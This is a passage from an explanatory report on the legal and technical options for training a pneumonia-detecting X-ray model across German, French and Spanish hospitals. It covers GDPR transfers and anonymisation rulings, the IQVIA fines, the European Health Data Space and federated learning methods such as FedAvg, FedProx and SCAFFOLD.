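The developer's server is in the United States, and Chapter V of the GDPR forbids the hospitals from sending personal data there unless a recognised legal instrument protects the data. A project with a sound legal basis and a valid Article 9 exception can still fail to meet this separate requirement. The rules on international transfers would not apply if the hospitals pooled the images on a server in Madrid and nobody outside the EU had access.

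The simplest instrument is an adequacy decision, a finding by the European Commission that a country's protection of personal data is essentially equivalent to the EU's. Since July 2023, such a decision has covered American companies that join the EU–US Data Privacy Framework. A developer outside the framework can sign the Commission's standard contractual clauses, but the hospitals must then assess whether American law, especially on government surveillance, would prevent the developer from complying with them. In April, the EDPB (2026) announced that it had approved the first European data-protection seal for transfers, so companies can also rely on certification.

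The Court of Justice struck down the framework's two predecessors, in 2015 and 2020. The EU's General Court upheld the present one in September 2025, and the claimant appealed. A careful project would therefore sign the standard clauses as well, so that it doesn't have to stop if the court annuls the framework. Article 49 also allows transfers with patients' consent, but regulators treat this as an exception and not as a basis for routine transfers.

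The developer could also rent a server in the EU and employ staff there to train the model. Its engineers in the United States could not simply log in to view the images, because remote access from outside the EU also counts as a transfer.

### What the rules cost

The best large-scale evidence on cost comes from business, not hospitals. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) uses a global cloud-computing company's records of how much data tens of thousands of firms stored and how much computing they bought from 2015 to 2021. It compares firms operating only in the EU with similar firms operating only in the United States, before and after the GDPR took effect in 2018. The comparison removes any trend that affected both groups equally, such as the general growth of cloud computing.

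Two years after the GDPR took effect, EU firms were storing 25.7 per cent less data and using 15.4 per cent less computing, relative to American firms, than before it. The researchers estimated that data would have had to become 22.4 per cent more expensive on average to explain these choices: 28.1 per cent for software firms, 20.3 for services and 15.3 for manufacturers. The increase was smaller for larger firms, which fits the idea that some compliance work costs much the same however many records a firm holds. If hospitals followed a similar pattern, the German one, with its 1,000 files, would bear the heaviest burden per image.

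Data are a small part of what most firms spend, so total production costs rose far less, by 0.62 per cent in software, 0.16 in services and 0.08 in manufacturing. Demirer and colleagues estimate that this increase comes to €18.1 billion a year across the EU industries they studied. The results held when they left out firms that used several cloud providers, and when they looked only at start-ups, which rarely have their own servers to move data to. But the study excludes multinational companies, and the 22.4 per cent is inferred from firms' behaviour rather than added up from compliance bills.

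Delay is harder to measure. The clearest example is the EDPB's research guidelines, which it announced in 2021 and adopted in April 2026, according to DLA Piper's *EDPB Guidelines on Scientific Research* (2026). Cross-border projects therefore spent about five years without the common interpretation they had been promised. Stephenson Harwood's *The European Data Protection Board Releases New Guidelines* (2026) describes research institutions and clinical trial sponsors dealing with diverging approaches across member states in the meantime. Both law firms advise clients on such problems, and neither estimates how long a typical project had to wait.

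Defenders of the GDPR can fairly reply that these studies leave out the benefits of privacy. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that they do not measure these benefits, which are hard to quantify, and a fall in stored data may be partly what the legislators wanted. The cloud records show how many gigabytes a firm stored but not what was in them. They therefore cannot show whether firms stopped keeping records that they never used, which would make people safer with little harm to anyone, or whether a hospital withheld images that would have helped a model to detect pneumonia, which would harm patients. The records also omit models that nobody built because the legal work looked too daunting, and the researchers acknowledge that their estimates do not cover effects on innovation.

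## Can records be anonymised or locked away so that they can be pooled?

The three hospitals can lower the legal barriers to central training in two ways. They can remove whatever ties the images to patients, so that the GDPR no longer covers the developer's copy. Or they can treat the images as personal data and put them in a controlled system, where the developer can train on them but cannot take them away. Anonymisation works well for tables of statistics but poorly for X-rays. A controlled system suits X-rays better, but the EU-wide version opens only in 2029, and the finished model may have to stay inside the system.

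### Personal data for the hospital but perhaps not for the developer

Lawyers long disagreed about whether coded records are personal data for a recipient that does not have the key. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) resolved much of that disagreement. The case arose from the collapse of the Spanish bank Banco Popular in 2017. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that winds up failing banks, asked the bank's former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should be compensated. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which never had the key. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU institutions' use of data, objected that the SRB had not told people that Deloitte would receive their comments.

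The court held that coded data may be anonymous for a recipient that cannot identify the people by any means it is reasonably likely to use, rejecting the EDPS's view that such data are personal data for everyone. But it also held that the SRB's duty to inform people depended on the SRB's own position when it collected the comments. The SRB could identify the commenters, so it had to name Deloitte as a recipient, whether or not Deloitte could identify them. The case concerned the data-protection regulation for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* (2025) notes that its definitions of personal data and pseudonymisation are identical to the GDPR's, so the reasoning applies to the GDPR too.

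Suppose the Spanish hospital sends the developer its 6,000 images labelled with codes and keeps the key. The images remain personal data for the hospital. For the developer, they are anonymous if it has no realistic way to get the key or identify patients by other means. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) contains a similar example, in which a hospital sends patient records to an independent research institute. Whether the records are personal data for the institute depends on the institute's own capabilities.

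The ruling would help the developer much more than the hospitals. With anonymous images, the developer would need no legal basis, no Article 9 exception and no end date for storage. The hospitals would still need all three for their own copies. According to the EDPB, anonymising data is itself processing, so a hospital needs a legal basis and an Article 9 exception to do it. Because the purpose here is different, the hospital can't assume that the original ones still apply. The hospitals must also tell their patients about the developer, for the same reason that the SRB had to tell people about Deloitte.

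The developer loses its own advantage if it works on the hospitals' instructions, because under the EDPB's draft a processor has to judge the data from the controller's position. Images that are personal data for the hospital are then personal data for the developer too. The law firm Covington finds this striking in its blog Inside Privacy (2026), because the SRB case was itself about sending data to a processor, a point the court could not take into account.

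The ruling also conflicts with the EDPB's draft Guidelines 01/2025 on pseudonymisation, issued in January 2025, which treated coded records as personal data even when one organisation held the records and another held the key. After the ruling, that no longer holds for every recipient. The draft still gives sound practical advice, which is to decide who must be unable to identify the patients and then keep the key and any other identifying information away from those people. The Council's position on the Digital Omnibus would add an article on pseudonymised data to the GDPR itself.

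### The EDPB's draft test

The draft on anonymisation dates from 7 July 2026. The EDPB took comments until 30 October, and the text was still a draft in early December. It updates an opinion from 2014 by the Article 29 Working Party, the EDPB's predecessor, and builds on the same three ideas:

- No Record Isolation: the data contain no combination of values that belongs to only one person.
- No Linkage: nobody can match a record to another dataset's record of the same person, with certainty or high likelihood.
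- No Inference: nobody can draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about one person from the data.

Data that pass all three criteria are safely anonymous. In 2014 the working party treated a dataset as personal if the organisation that released it kept the original records. Under the draft, an organisation can keep the originals and still produce data that are anonymous for somebody else. Failing a criterion also no longer rules out anonymity, but it calls for a closer look at whether anyone could really pick out a person and treat them differently.

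The first criterion is harder to meet than it looks. Suppose each of the German hospital's 1,000 patients is equally likely to have any combination of 80 birth years, two sexes and ten postcode areas. With m possible combinations, the chance that a given patient shares theirs with nobody is (1 − 1/m)⁹⁹⁹. Here m is 1,600, so the chance is about 54%.

| Details left in the file | Possible combinations | Patients who are alone in theirs |
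|---|---|---|
| Birth year and sex | 160 | about 2 |
| Birth year, sex and postcode area | 1,600 | about 535 |
| Birth year, sex, postcode area and month of X-ray | 19,200 | about 949 |
| Ten-year age band, sex and postcode area | 160 | about 2 |

The numbers are only rough because real patients are not spread evenly, but each added detail isolates far more people. Replacing birth years with age bands helps a great deal, though the developer can then no longer study a 61-year-old's risk separately from a 69-year-old's.

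The second step is to ask who could use an isolated record, and the EDPB offers two ways to do so. In the simplified approach, the hospital assumes that everybody has access to every technique and every other dataset. In the contextual approach, it lists the people who could realistically get the data, including hackers and careless employees, and what each could do. The contextual approach is closer to the legal standard, but a hospital that overlooks somebody can wrongly conclude that its data are anonymous. A contract that forbids the developer to re-identify patients is useful but does not count as a legal prohibition. The EDPB also warns in the draft that AI agents will probably make re-identification cheaper and faster, so a dataset that is anonymous in 2026 may not stay so.

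The third criterion, No Inference, matters most for machine learning. A conclusion about a person violates it only if it depends on that person's own record. To test this, the EDPB suggests comparing the release with one produced by the same process from the same records, minus that person's. If both releases support the same conclusion about the person, the conclusion comes from knowledge about people in general. For example, the hospitals' data may show that smokers over 70 often get pneumonia, and a doctor may infer that a 75-year-old smoker is at risk. The release would have shown that without his record. If only the release made with his record reveals that he had pneumonia in March, that release contains information about him.

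The draft applies this criterion to AI models and synthetic data, which it treats as aggregated data that capture correlations. Someone who knows a few facts about a patient could prompt a model with them and obtain a new fact. If that fact depends on the patient's record, the model fails the criterion. Each trained model therefore needs its own assessment of whether it is anonymous.

### Why X-rays, genomes and free text resist anonymisation

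The EDPB counts any images of a person as part of their record, and no two chest X-rays are the same. The Spanish hospital can delete the name from the file header and black out text in the corner of the picture, but the shape of the ribs, collarbones and heart remains. In *Deep learning-based patient re-identification is able to exploit the biometric nature of medical chest X-ray data*, Packhäuser, Gündel and colleagues (2022) trained a network on the public NIH collection to judge whether two X-rays came from the same person. It was right 95.6 per cent of the time on patients it had not seen, with an AUC of 0.994.

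The network does not produce a name, so an attacker also needs a second X-ray of the same patient with a name attached. Few people outside hospitals have one, which is the best argument for treating coded X-rays as anonymous under the contextual approach. But if the developer sells its finished product as an online service, hospitals will send it new images of named patients, some of whom may be in the training set. Putting the training images on the public internet would be riskier still, since any hospital that has treated one of these patients could then make the match.

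A hospital can blur or distort the images, but this may remove the faint patch that shows pneumonia. Packhäuser, Folle and colleagues (2023) tried to avoid this in *Deep Learning-based Anonymization of Chest Radiographs*. They trained a network to warp each X-ray just enough to confuse a second network that recognised patients, while a third network checked that signs of disease survived. The recognising network's AUC fell from 0.818 to 0.577, with little loss in detecting disease. This is promising, but 0.577 is still better than guessing, and a stronger recognition method might do better. Developers should want to remove the metal tokens and text markers that helped Zech and colleagues' network to recognise the hospital, regardless of privacy, because they are no use for diagnosis.

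Genomes are even harder to anonymise. In 2004 Lin, Owen and Altman calculated that between 30 and 80 independent positions in a person's DNA, out of the millions that vary, are enough to single that person out. Gymrek, McGuire and colleagues (2013) traced DNA sequences to names in *Identifying Personal Genomes by Surname Inference*. They compared markers on the Y chromosome, which usually passes from father to son along with the surname, with public genealogy websites, then narrowed the search by age and state. They identified nearly 50 people who had taken part in research anonymously. Deleting rare variants would make such matches harder, but researchers need those variants to study rare diseases. People can also expose their relatives by uploading their own DNA.

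Free text has the opposite problem, since the identifying parts are easy to remove but hard to find. Radiologists may write a patient's name, a daughter's phone number or a description such as "the mayor" anywhere in a report. If each of the 10,000 X-rays comes with a report that contains one name, software that finds 99 per cent of the names leaves 100 in the training set. Under the EDPB's draft, a dataset that is anonymous for most of the people in it but personal for a few counts as personal data as a whole, unless the holder separates the two parts and handles them differently.

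### The fines on IQVIA

The EDPB's *Italian DPA fines IQVIA EUR 7 000 000 for unlawful processing* (2026) reports that the Italian data-protection authority, the Garante, fined IQVIA's Italian subsidiary €7 million on 23 September 2026. IQVIA analyses health data for clients including pharmaceutical companies. The subsidiary held records of about one million patients of 800 general practitioners and wrongly maintained that the records were anonymous.

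Each patient had one permanent code, under which every diagnosis, prescription, test and vaccination was filed, together with the patient's year of birth, sex and location. The Garante found that this combination made it possible to single patients out and perhaps re-identify them by reasonably available means. The data were therefore still personal, and IQVIA had breached its obligations. It had no proper legal basis, had not informed the patients adequately, had set no suitable storage periods and had done no impact assessment.

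*Who Can Defend Your Anonymised Data?* (Hennis, 2026) describes how IQVIA relied on k-anonymity, which requires at least k people to share each combination of listed details. IQVIA's assessment gave a final risk value of 3, which the company called low. The Garante replied that k-anonymity covers only some of the details in a record, so the rest can still isolate a person. In the table above, a hospital that checked only birth year and sex would find that almost nobody has a unique combination, though the month and the postcode area isolate nearly everybody. The Garante also held that the ability to re-identify people is enough for the data to count as personal, even if the company never meant to use that ability.

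The plainest failure was in the free-text fields. Doctors had typed identifying details into them, the extraction software had not removed those details, and IQVIA had not checked. The database directly identified about 3,370 patients, roughly one in 300, and also held health information about some 3,080 of them.

IQVIA also invoked the SRB ruling. According to Hennis, it presented itself as a technical and financial partner in a project led by a doctors' professional society. But it had chosen and paid for the extraction software and owned the database, so the Garante treated it as the controller from the moment the data left the doctors' files. A company that designs the whole data flow cannot claim to be an outside recipient. IQVIA has reserved the right to appeal.

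France's data-protection authority, CNIL, had already rejected a similar argument. Its *Health data* (2026) describes a €5 million fine imposed in May on IQVIA's French subsidiary, whose two databases drew on about 14,000 pharmacies and several thousand doctors and covered tens of millions of people. IQVIA argued that the SRB ruling made the data anonymous. CNIL disagreed, citing the unique code for each patient, the depth of the data and the possibility of combining them with public information. It added that IQVIA had not disputed before the ruling that the data were personal, and had itself applied for CNIL's authorisations.

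The American developer would resemble IQVIA if it wrote the software that extracts the X-rays, decided which fields to keep and ran the server. It would resemble the independent institute in the EDPB's example if the hospitals planned the release and removed the identifying details themselves. The Garante's order makes a similar distinction. IQVIA has 120 days to bring its own processing into line with the GDPR, or else the doctors must anonymise the records independently of the company. Even if the hospitals anonymise the records themselves, a lasting code for each patient is a problem, and the developer needs one to separate the training and test sets. The hospitals could avoid this by splitting the records themselves and sending two files without codes.

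A fine of this size was new. An earlier Italian case against the local subsidiary of THIN, an international patient database, ended with a fine of only €15,000, according to Mondaq's *Did I Really Anonymize That Data?*.

### The American list

The United States, the developer's own country, has a much simpler rule. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) governs health data held by American doctors, hospitals, insurers and their contractors, and it allows two methods of de-identifying that data. The first, called Safe Harbor, requires the organisation to remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, telephone numbers, medical record numbers, full-face photographs, all parts of dates except the year, and most geographic units smaller than a state. The first three digits of a postcode may stay if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover. The organisation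 must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining data could identify somebody. The second method is to have an expert certify that the risk of re-identification is very small.

A chest X-ray without its header and markings passes Safe Harbor, because a lung image is not on the list of identifiers that must be removed. An American hospital could therefore give 6,000 such images to the developer without asking anybody, and HIPAA would no longer apply to them. The hospital may include a code for each patient if it does not derive the code from information about the patient. Much of the Italian database might also have passed without the names and detailed locations.

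The American rule is easier to follow and to check, and the limited evidence on its safety is fairly reassuring. *Harder Than You Think* (Kwok and Lafky, 2011) describes an attempt to re-identify about 15,000 hospital records that met the Safe Harbor standard, using commercially available data. The team correctly identified two people. But the test involved tabular records, and Safe Harbor's list of details to remove predates neural networks that can match one X-ray to another. The European test considers what somebody could do with the details that remain, not just which ones have been removed, so it is harder to pass but goes out of date less quickly. A file prepared for American use may therefore not be anonymous in Europe.

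### Synthetic records

Another idea is to train a generator on the real X-rays and pool the synthetic images it produces. In principle, no synthetic image belongs to a real patient, but generators can memorise the images they are trained on. *Unconditional latent diffusion models memorize patient imaging data* (Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues, 2025) reports that diffusion models, the type behind most image generators, memorised more than a third of their training images when trained on medical scans including X-rays. More than two thirds of the synthetic images were copies of real ones.

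Larger training sets and smaller generators reduced the copying, so the German hospital, with 1,000 images, would run the greatest risk of it. The hospital would also need a legal basis to train its generator on personal data, as it would for any other use. The *RoentMod* experiments showed that synthetic images still do not fully replace real ones, so they are better suited to testing software before the real data arrive than to training the final model.

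### The European Health Data Space

Records in a secure processing environment are still personal data, but the environment restricts what people can do with them. Approved users log in, analyse the data on the system's own computers and take out only results that somebody has checked. Engineers can still inspect the images, so they keep the main practical benefits of pooling.

Under Regulation (EU) 2025/327, which set up the European Health Data Space, researchers across the EU will normally access health data through such environments. The regulation entered into force in March 2025. Its rules on reuse apply from 26 March 2029 for most kinds of data, including X-rays in electronic health records, and from March 2031 for genomic data, clinical trial data and a few other kinds.

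Each member state must have a health data access body to decide on applications. The developer would file one application for all three countries, describing the purpose, the data it needs and the people who will use them. The data may be used to train and test algorithms, including AI systems, but not for advertising or decisions on insurance premiums. Each access body would decide on its own country's data, normally within three months and at most six. Hospitals must hand over the data on request, usually within another three months. A slow case could take close to a year, which is not obviously faster than negotiating with three hospitals, but a hospital can no longer simply refuse.

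The access body provides anonymous data if that is enough for the purpose. Otherwise it provides coded data, and the developer never gets the key. The developer's approved staff work in the environment, which logs what they do, and they may not try to re-identify anybody. The developer must publish its results within 18 months of finishing.

The regulation also supplies the exception that Article 9 of the GDPR requires for health data, which removes the hardest obstacle described in the previous section. The developer still needs an Article 6 basis, such as legitimate interest. Member states may add stricter rules for genetic data, biobanks and wellness apps, but X-rays are not on that list, so the differences between German, French and Spanish law should matter less.

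Patients do not have to consent, but they can opt out at any time without giving a reason and can reverse the opt-out later. An opt-out does not affect permits that an access body has already granted, and member states may allow exceptions to the opt-out for certain public-interest purposes. In England, about one patient in twenty has used a national opt-out from the use of their records for research and planning. At that rate, the three hospitals would lose about 500 of their 10,000 images. That is probably far fewer than they would lose if they had to ask every patient for consent, but the loss could still bias the model.

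### England's environment, and whether a model can leave

England already has a national environment of this kind, which its health service opened to researchers during the COVID-19 pandemic, and it has proved useful for counting rare events across the whole country. *Linked electronic health records for research on a nationwide cohort of more than 54 million people in England* (Wood, Denholm and colleagues, 2021) used it to link the records of 54.4 million people, more than 96 per cent of the population. Whiteley, Ip and colleagues (2022) then compared 46 million adults before and after COVID-19 vaccination. Among people under 70, they found about twice the usual rate of a rare clot in the veins of the brain after the AstraZeneca vaccine. Only a few people per million were affected, so a study of one hospital, or even ten, would have missed it.

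Training a model there has been more contentious. In May 2025, researchers in London announced that they were training Foresight, a model that predicts medical events, inside the environment on the coded records of 57 million people. They kept the model inside too, and limited it to COVID-19 research. Within weeks, the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners complained that nobody had consulted them about this use of family doctors' records, and NHS England paused the project's access to the data. No record had leaked, but the doctors objected to the purpose for which the records were used, and a secure environment does not resolve that objection.

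Whether a model may leave is also the main open question for the European Health Data Space. Users can download only non-personal data, and the download rule does not mention trained models. A checker can remove cells with very few patients from a table of averages, but cannot inspect millions of parameters in the same way. Before letting a model out, an access body would have to be satisfied that nobody could extract a patient's data from it. To do this, the body would probably attack the model itself or rely on the developer's tests. The European Commission is due to set technical requirements for the environments by March 2027, which may settle part of the question.

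If the model has to stay in the environment, the developer can still publish its accuracy and other findings, which is enough for a research project but would not be enough for a product. The three hospitals would have to send every new patient's X-ray into the environment to get a reading, and a hospital in a fourth country would have to do the same to use the model.

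## How does federated learning train a model without moving the records?

Federated learning sends the model to each hospital, which trains it on its own images, using its own computers, and sends out only the changed parameters. The records stay where they are, whereas a secure processing environment gathers copies of the X-rays in one system. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, by McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google (2016), introduced the term and the standard method, federated averaging. The team wanted to learn from the photos and typed text on people's phones without copying either to a data centre.

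### One round of federated averaging

A server coordinates the training but never receives an image. It starts with a model whose parameters are random or come from earlier training, and then repeats the following round:

1. The server sends the current model to all three hospitals.
2. Each hospital trains the model on its own images, with the same small corrections against the gradient as in ordinary training.
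3. Each hospital sends back its new parameters, or the difference between them and the ones it received. This is the model update.
4. The server averages the results, giving each hospital a weight equal to its share of the records. The average is the model for the next round.

With K participants, n_k records at participant k, n records in total and θ_k for the parameters after local training at participant k, the averaging step is

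θ_new = (n₁/n) · θ₁ + (n₂/n) · θ₂ + … + (n_K/n) · θ_K

Suppose one of the model's parameters is 0.4 at the start of a round. After local training it is 0.2 in Germany, 0.5 in France and 0.6 in Spain. The hospitals hold 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000 images, so their weights are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6:

0.1 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.02 + 0.15 + 0.36 = 0.53

If the hospitals send only their changes (−0.2, +0.1 and +0.2), the weighted average change is +0.13, which also gives 0.53. The server does the same for every other parameter.

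These weights are the ones in the loss for pooled training, so the two methods aim at the same target. If each hospital takes only one step per round, using all its images at once, the average is

0.1 · (θ − η∇L_Germany) + 0.3 · (θ − η∇L_France) + 0.6 · (θ − η∇L_Spain) = θ − η∇L(θ)

This is the same step that a central server would take with all 10,000 images. But a model needs many steps, and a separate round for each would be slow. McMahan and colleagues therefore let each participant take many steps before the server averages. In one test, they divided images of handwritten digits at random among 100 simulated participants. The one-step version needed 626 rounds to reach 99 per cent accuracy, and the fastest many-step version needed 18.

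Averaging works only if the local models start from the same parameters. When McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit-reading networks that started from different random values, the result was much worse than either network. Two networks can do the same job with their parts in a different order, so the same parameter may have a different role in each. When both networks started from the same values, their average had a lower loss on the full training set than either network alone.

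### Hospitals, phones and two ways to divide records

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Kairouz et al., 2019) describes two settings, cross-silo and cross-device, that share this procedure but differ in most practical respects.

| | Institutions (cross-silo) | Phones (cross-device) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of participants | 2 to 100 | up to 10 billion |
| Availability | nearly always online | only some at a time, often at night |
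| Participation | all can join every round | 50 to 5,000 per round, each usually only once per model |
| Dropouts | few | 5 per cent or more in each round |

Training a model on phones typically takes 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days. Google has trained models this way for its mobile keyboard. The three hospitals belong in the first column, and much of the advice about training on phones does not apply to them.

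Records can be split between organisations by person or by feature. The three hospitals hold the same kind of data about different patients, so their records are split by person, which engineers call a horizontal split. Federated averaging suits this case because every hospital can train the whole model. If a hospital held the X-rays and a separate laboratory held the same patients' blood tests, the records would be split by feature, or vertically. Neither organisation could train the whole model alone. They would have to exchange intermediate results instead of parameters so that each could calculate its part of the gradient. They would also have to compare identifiers to work out which patients they have in common.

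### Why local models drift apart

Taking many local steps reduces the number of averaging rounds, but it lets the hospitals' models move apart between them. While the Spanish hospital trains alone, there are no French images to contradict the link between its portable X-ray machine and pneumonia, so its model may rely on that link more and more until the next averaging. Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues (2019) call this client drift in *SCAFFOLD*. Each local model moves towards the parameters that suit its own records, and the average of those parameters may not be the best for all the records together.

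Take two hospitals with equally many records and a model with a single parameter θ. Their losses are

L_A(θ) = 4θ² and L_B(θ) = (θ − 1)²

Hospital A's loss is lowest at 0 and hospital B's at 1, but the same distance from the best value costs A four times as much. The pooled loss is therefore lowest at 0.2, nearer to A's best value. If both hospitals train until they finish, A sends back 0, B sends back 1 and the server averages them to 0.5. Every later round ends in the same way, so more rounds don't help. With a step size of 0.05, the result depends on the number of local steps:

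| Local steps per round | Where the shared parameter settles |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.40 |
| Until both finish | 0.50 |

The average is inaccurate because the server receives each hospital's final value but not how steeply that hospital's loss rises around it. Smaller steps reduce the error but slow training.

FedProx, a method that Li, Sahu and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Federated Optimization in Heterogeneous Networks*, keeps each local model close to the shared one. Each hospital minimises its own loss plus a penalty for moving away from the parameters the server sent:

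L_k(θ) + (μ/2) · (θ − θ_server)²

The number μ sets the strength of the penalty. In the example, when both hospitals train until they finish, μ = 8 moves the final value from 0.50 to 0.29, and μ = 32 moves it to 0.23. The stronger penalty also slows progress. The distance to the final value shrinks by 35 per cent per round with μ = 8 but only 13 per cent with μ = 32.

SCAFFOLD changes the direction of each local step instead. Each hospital keeps an estimate c_k of its own gradient, and the server keeps the average c of all the estimates. A local step is then

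θ ← θ − η · (∇L_k(θ) − c_k + c)

so the hospital replaces its own usual direction with everybody's. At the pooled optimum of 0.2, hospital A's gradient is 1.6 and hospital B's is −1.6, which average to zero. With ordinary steps, both hospitals would move away from 0.2. Once A subtracts 1.6 and B subtracts −1.6, both corrected gradients are zero and neither moves, however many steps they take. According to *Scaffold with Stochastic Gradients* (2025), this is the ideal correction, and the hospitals' estimates approach it during training.

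The correction roughly doubles the amount of data each hospital sends, because the change in c_k is sent along with the model update. Each hospital must also store c_k between rounds. This is easy for a hospital, but a stored c_k is of little use on a phone that takes part only once.

Karimireddy and colleagues compared the methods on images of handwritten characters divided among 100 simulated participants. In the hardest version, each participant had only a few different characters. Federated averaging needed 258 rounds to reach 50 per cent accuracy when participants made one pass through their data per round, and 711 when they made ten. SCAFFOLD needed 77 and 286 rounds in the same two settings. When a tenth of the data was random instead of sorted by character, extra local training helped both methods, and federated averaging needed only 25 rounds with ten passes. Three hospitals that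 all X-ray chests probably have more similar data than these participants did, so drift should be milder for them.

FedProx was the slowest of the three, taking more than 1,000 rounds on the sorted data, but Karimireddy and colleagues fixed μ at 1 and note that tuning it might help. Li and colleagues had found that FedProx was, on average, 22 percentage points more accurate than federated averaging when participants differed greatly. Some of that gain may come from FedProx's use of unfinished work from slow participants, which federated averaging usually discards. Plain federated averaging is still the most widely used method, according to Sáinz-Pardo Díaz and López García (2026) in *Privacy Preserving Machine Learning Workflow*. They use "client drift" differently, to mean differences in the data themselves, such as those between two hospitals' scanners.

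Neither remedy helps if the hospitals label the same image differently. If German radiologists record a possible pneumonia as positive and Spanish ones do not, no single model can match both sets of labels. Avent and colleagues suggest some form of personalisation in such cases. For example, each hospital could train the shared model a little further on its own images and keep the result.

### What a project needs in practice

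Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025), in *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, interviewed 21 people with experience of federated projects between organisations, mostly in healthcare and finance. Few of them saw the volume of communication as a major obstacle, although much of the research is about reducing it. A model with 10 million parameters takes up about 40 megabytes, so a hospital that receives and returns it 100 times transfers roughly 8 gigabytes, which an ordinary connection can handle. The number of rounds has more effect on how long training takes, because in each round the server normally waits for every hospital, including the slowest.

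The participants first need a common data format. One interviewee described a field that one organisation calls "address" and another calls "location". Another said that many companies still keep their data in spreadsheets. Health researchers often convert their records to shared standards such as OMOP, a common layout for patient databases, and FHIR, a format for exchanging health records. The three hospitals would have to agree on image size, whether bone appears white or black, and what counts as pneumonia. Each would then have to prepare its own files, because nobody else can open them.

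Each hospital also needs a computer that can train the model, and permission to connect it to the server. In one of the projects that Kuo and colleagues studied, hospital IT departments refused to give the developers administrator access, and the developers expected to have to visit some hospitals in person. Pirmani and colleagues warn that mismatched equipment can block a project even when the legal agreements and the data are ready.

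*Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure for Global Multi-Centre Healthcare Research* (Zhang, Kreuter and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform set up at five institutions in the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, India and The Gambia. Hospital networks often block incoming connections, so the hospital always opens the connection to the server. Before each round, the server checks that the study and the hospital's membership in it are still valid, and it refuses the hospital's update if either has expired. Without this check, a hospital could go on training after its ethics approval had run out. The platform ran at real sites, but Zhang and colleagues tested its medical usefulness in a simulation. The reviews they cite found that only about 5 per cent of healthcare studies of federated learning involved real deployment.

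The hospitals have to trust whoever runs the server. In every deployment that Kuo and colleagues heard about, a single trusted organisation coordinated the work, signed up participants, combined the updates and monitored the system. Contracts covered the training procedure, the data each participant would contribute, the use of the model and the penalties for breaches. If the American developer ran the server, it would receive every hospital's updates, which can reveal information about patients.

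Organisations must also want to take part. The interviewees said that organisations with the least data often gain the most, so groups tend to form among organisations of similar size. The Spanish hospital, with 6,000 images, might reasonably ask what it gets in return for improving a model for the German hospital.

### Variants and what each one sends

Federated learning can work without a server. The *TechDispatch on Federated Learning* (European Union, 2025) describes a version in which participants send their parameters directly to one another, and each can then average what it receives. This removes the central point of failure, but someone still has to choose the model, set the step size and find out why training fails when it does.

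Split learning divides the network between a hospital and a server. *Split learning for health* (Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues, 2018) describes how the hospital runs each image through the first few layers and sends the resulting numbers to the server, which runs the remaining layers. The server then sends back the gradient at the point where the two parts meet, and the hospital uses it to update its own layers. In the simplest version the hospital also sends the diagnoses, but in another it keeps the last layers as well, so the diagnoses never leave.

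The main advantage of split learning is that each participant does less computing. With 100 participants, Vepakomma and colleagues report 0.15 trillion calculations per participant for split learning and 29.4 trillion for federated learning. On a different test, split learning sent twice as much data as federated learning with 100 participants (6 gigabytes against 3) but half as much with 500. The amount sent grows with the number of images in split learning and with the size of the model in federated learning, so a project with three hospitals would probably send less data with federated averaging. *Split Learning for Distributed Collaborative Training of Deep Learning Models* (2023) reports that the two approaches produced similarly useful models in experiments on five health datasets. With split learning, however, a hospital that has only the first layers needs the server's help to read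 every new X-ray.

Each hospital can also train its own model to completion and send it to the developer once. The developer then merges the three models or averages their predictions. This method allows the most drift, because no averaging takes place during training. In the two-hospital example, simple averaging gives 0.5 instead of 0.2. Several of the researchers Kuo and colleagues interviewed still valued separate models because they make it easier for a hospital to leave. If the French hospital withdraws, the developer can subtract its model from the average. After many rounds of federated averaging, however, the French images have also influenced the German and Spanish updates, so the developer may have to start training again.

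## Do federated models generalise as well as pooled ones?

A federated model usually performs better than a model trained at one site. In the few studies that also trained a pooled model, the federated model matched it or came close, but the evidence for this is thinner. Comparing all three requires someone to hold every record in one place, and anyone who can do that has little need for federated learning. Most three-way comparisons are therefore simulations, in which researchers split data they already hold into artificial sites. The large projects that trained across real institutions had no pooled model to compare with, because nobody could bring the records together.

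### A test of all three options

Zhang and colleagues ran one of these simulations with 54,446 blood samples from 25 donation centres in England. A small neural network predicted from a routine blood count whether the donor was short of iron. The average AUC across the centres was 0.845 for models trained at a single centre and 0.872 for both federated and pooled training.

Federated training helped 24 of the 25 centres, and it helped most where the local model was weakest. The one centre that performed slightly worse had the best local model, with an AUC of 0.898. The gap between the best and worst English regions shrank from 0.117 to 0.065.

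Zhang and colleagues' federated model matched the pooled one, but they used a personalised method, which adapts the shared model to each centre, while the pooled model was the same for all centres. A pooled model adapted in the same way might have outperformed the federated one. All 25 centres also belonged to one trial and took part in the training, so the result is weak evidence of how well a federated model would work at a hospital that contributed no data.

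*Federated Learning in Healthcare Ethics*, a review from January 2026, is less favourable to federated models. It reports that federated imaging models often reach 85 to 95 per cent of the performance of pooled ones. At that rate, if a pooled X-ray model had an AUC of 0.90, its federated counterpart would score between 0.765 and 0.855. That loss is larger than the gain from federation in the blood-count study. But the range is for medical imaging in general, so it is a rough guide at best.

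### EXAM: 20 hospitals and the first year of Covid-19

Dayan, Roth and Zhong (2021), in *Federated learning for predicting clinical outcomes in patients with COVID-19*, trained a model called EXAM to predict which emergency patients with Covid-19 would soon need oxygen or a ventilator. They used 16,148 cases from 20 institutions on four continents. EXAM used a chest X-ray and the patient's age, vital signs and laboratory results to give one risk score for the next 24 hours and another for the next 72.

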